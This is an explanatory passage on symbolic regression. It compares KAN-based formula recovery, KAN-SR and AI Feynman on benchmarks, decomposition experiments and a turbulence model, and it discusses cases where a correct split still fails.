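In the original KAN paper, Liu and colleagues read formulas directly from the network. Training penalises unnecessary connections, the user removes the weak ones, and the software matches the remaining curves to named functions. This avoids the derivative tests and their errors, but the user has to choose the penalties carefully. *KAN 2.0* adds the option of starting with few connections. For q(E + vB·sin θ), the force on a charge in electric and magnetic fields, the initial network needed only minor changes.

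KAN-SR, the 2025 method by Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, combines a direct reading with decomposition. Its KANs have one layer, made of several units whose outputs add up. Each unit either adds or multiplies one-variable functions of all the inputs. The program fits every learned function with candidates from a library and chooses the one with the lowest value of

error × 5^Θ,

where Θ is a complexity that the developers assigned by hand. A candidate with a complexity one point higher has to reduce the error to less than a fifth to win. The program then refits all the constants together.

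A direct reading can handle functions that have no useful tree. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂²x₃ has a flat tree because x₂ belongs to both terms, but two multiplying units represent it exactly. The tree helps with sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), which a single layer can only approximate because no finite sum of products of one-variable functions equals 1/√(x₂² + x₃²). Splitting off the sine leaves 1/√(x₂² + x₃²), and the reciprocal of its square is x₂² + x₃², which a single adding unit can represent. When a direct fit fails, KAN-SR can apply similar transformations to outputs, such as taking their logarithm.

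### KAN-SR on a harder benchmark

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tested KAN-SR on SRSD, a benchmark of 240 data sets based on the Feynman equations. Its input ranges are more realistic than AI Feynman's, which mostly ran from 1 to 5, and some of SRSD's span many orders of magnitude. A second version of each problem adds irrelevant inputs. The following table gives the percentage of formulas each program recovered. PySR evolves formulas, and uDSR combines several search methods with neural networks.

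| Program | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy, irrelevant inputs | Medium, irrelevant inputs | Hard, irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-SR | 93.3 | 60.0 | 12.0 | 86.7 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
| PySR | 60.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| uDSR | 50.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| AI Feynman | 30.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are for groups of 30, 40 and 50 problems, so without irrelevant inputs, KAN-SR solved 58 of the 120 problems, PySR 32 and AI Feynman 11. With noise equal to 10 per cent of the typical output, KAN-SR's rates in the three groups fell to 53.3, 25 and 4 per cent.

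AI Feynman's drop from a perfect score in 2020 to 11 of 120 shows how much the original result depended on convenient data. A network has difficulty fitting an output that spans many orders of magnitude, as the gravitational-wave equation had already shown, and the fitting errors affect every later step.

KAN-SR's lead is harder to interpret. Its rules for finding symmetries and separability come from the first AI Feynman, so better rules can't explain the difference between 58 and 11. Its input scaling, one-layer KANs, library and its own brute-force search are more likely explanations. That search starts with forms such as θ₁x₀x₁x₂x₃ + θ₂, which match many simple physics formulas without decomposition. Also, the rates for the other programs come from an earlier study, not from new runs under the same conditions.

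Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez switched off KAN-SR's deeper networks in all their experiments to show the value of searching for simplifications. This shows that deeper networks aren't necessary for these results. Measuring what decomposition contributes would also require running the program without the simplification step.

### Comparing the same solver with and without decomposition

To make this comparison, Deng and colleagues gave five existing formula-finding programs, including PySR, the same problems undivided, divided by AI Feynman's criteria, and divided by their own criteria. They ran each experiment five times and measured the accuracy of the fit and how often a program recovered the exact formula. They report that their criteria found more structure than AI Feynman's and improved accuracy and exact recovery overall. Separate experiments tested splitting a function from the top and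 merging its inputs from the bottom.

Since the solver stays the same, any improvement in these experiments must come from the decomposition. But none of the experiments uses a trained network. A trained network would cause some wrong splits and add errors to the targets, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. Deng and colleagues mention another 2026 method, NestyNet-SR, which does take its derivatives from networks.

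The comparison with AI Feynman also depends on the setup. Deng and colleagues switched off every brute-force search, because such a search could solve a problem that the criteria had failed to divide. This is sensible for comparing criteria, but it removes the step that AI Feynman 2.0 uses to find h, so the results can't be used to rank the complete programs.

The score for structure is also relative. A method scores 0 if it finds no valid split, 0.5 if it finds a valid split that is less complete than another method's, and 1 if its split is the most complete. If a formula allows five splits and the best method finds two, that method still scores 1.

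### A turbulence model without direct data

AI Feynman has also served as the last step in a larger procedure. In *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for formulas for the Reynolds stress, which describes how turbulent fluctuations affect the average flow. Their data contained velocities but no measured stresses, so they had no table of inputs and outputs to fit a formula to. A program that evolves formulas would have to run a flow simulation to test each candidate, often over thousands of generations.

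They instead trained a neural network inside the simulation, adjusting it until the simulated velocities matched the data. Its inputs included up to six quantities calculated from the average flow. To find out which inputs mattered, they shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the network's error changed. They then removed the unimportant inputs and ran AI Feynman on the network's outputs.

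For flow in a square duct, the method recovered the known formulas behind the data. For flow over a series of hills, Wu and colleagues report that removing inputs made training much more efficient and that the resulting formulas worked satisfactorily in other cases. This supports selecting inputs before searching for a formula, as AI Feynman's zero scores with irrelevant inputs also suggest. These results don't show how much the splits helped.

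AI Feynman also loses a safeguard in this application, because without measured stresses it can't recompute the second part's target from the original data. The network's errors therefore stay in every part. A user can still check the final formula by running the simulation with it and comparing the results with the measured velocities.

### When a correct split isn't enough

Decomposition reduces the number of inputs, so it has nothing left to do once a part has only one. Udrescu and colleagues give the example

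α³·e^(−α)·cos α·sin α·(cos α·sin²α − 1)·(β − 5).

AI Feynman 2.0 correctly separated α from β. The function of β is trivial, but the function of α was too long to find by brute-force search, and none of the structural tests apply to a function of one variable. One can still plot such a function and use it as a numerical curve, even though the formula is incomplete.

The program can also miss a short function that isn't on its list of functions. In another example, AI Feynman 2.0 separated γ and χ from the remaining inputs but didn't find the factor tanh γ. Its list didn't include tanh, so it would have had to build (e^(2γ) − 1)/(e^(2γ) + 1) in a search limited to one minute. Udrescu and colleagues expect that a longer search or a larger list would solve this case.

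KANs have the same difficulty when they match curves to a library. *KAN 2.0* describes a network that learned the relativistic kinetic energy

(1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1

as a function of velocity. The software failed to identify the curve because it compares curves only with simple functions, and this one is a function of v². The remedy was to train another small KAN on the curve, with the first function fixed as a square and only the second left to learn. This works if someone guesses the first function correctly.

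Modules with two or more inputs raise a similar problem, because the gradient test gives no formula for h. If the search for h fails, the network's output, with the other inputs held fixed, can replace h. The search could then continue with fewer inputs, but the network's errors would enter the new column, and part of the final formula would remain a numerical map.

Even when the search returns a formula for every part, one of them can be wrong. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez simulated a fermentation in which the biomass X grows by consuming a substrate S at the rate

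30.87·X·S / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4)).

They generated 12 runs of 80 hours, added 2 per cent noise, and estimated the growth rates with a neural network. KAN-SR returned

0.25·X·S / (S + 103.51).

Each formula is a function of X times a function of S, so both have the same tree. The recovered formula lacks the term X + 121.87, which slows growth when biomass is high. The starting conditions and the yield imply that X never rose above about 7, where this term reduces growth by only about 5 per cent. The recovered formula therefore predicted the concentrations accurately within the range of the data. Distinguishing the two formulas would require runs with much more biomass.
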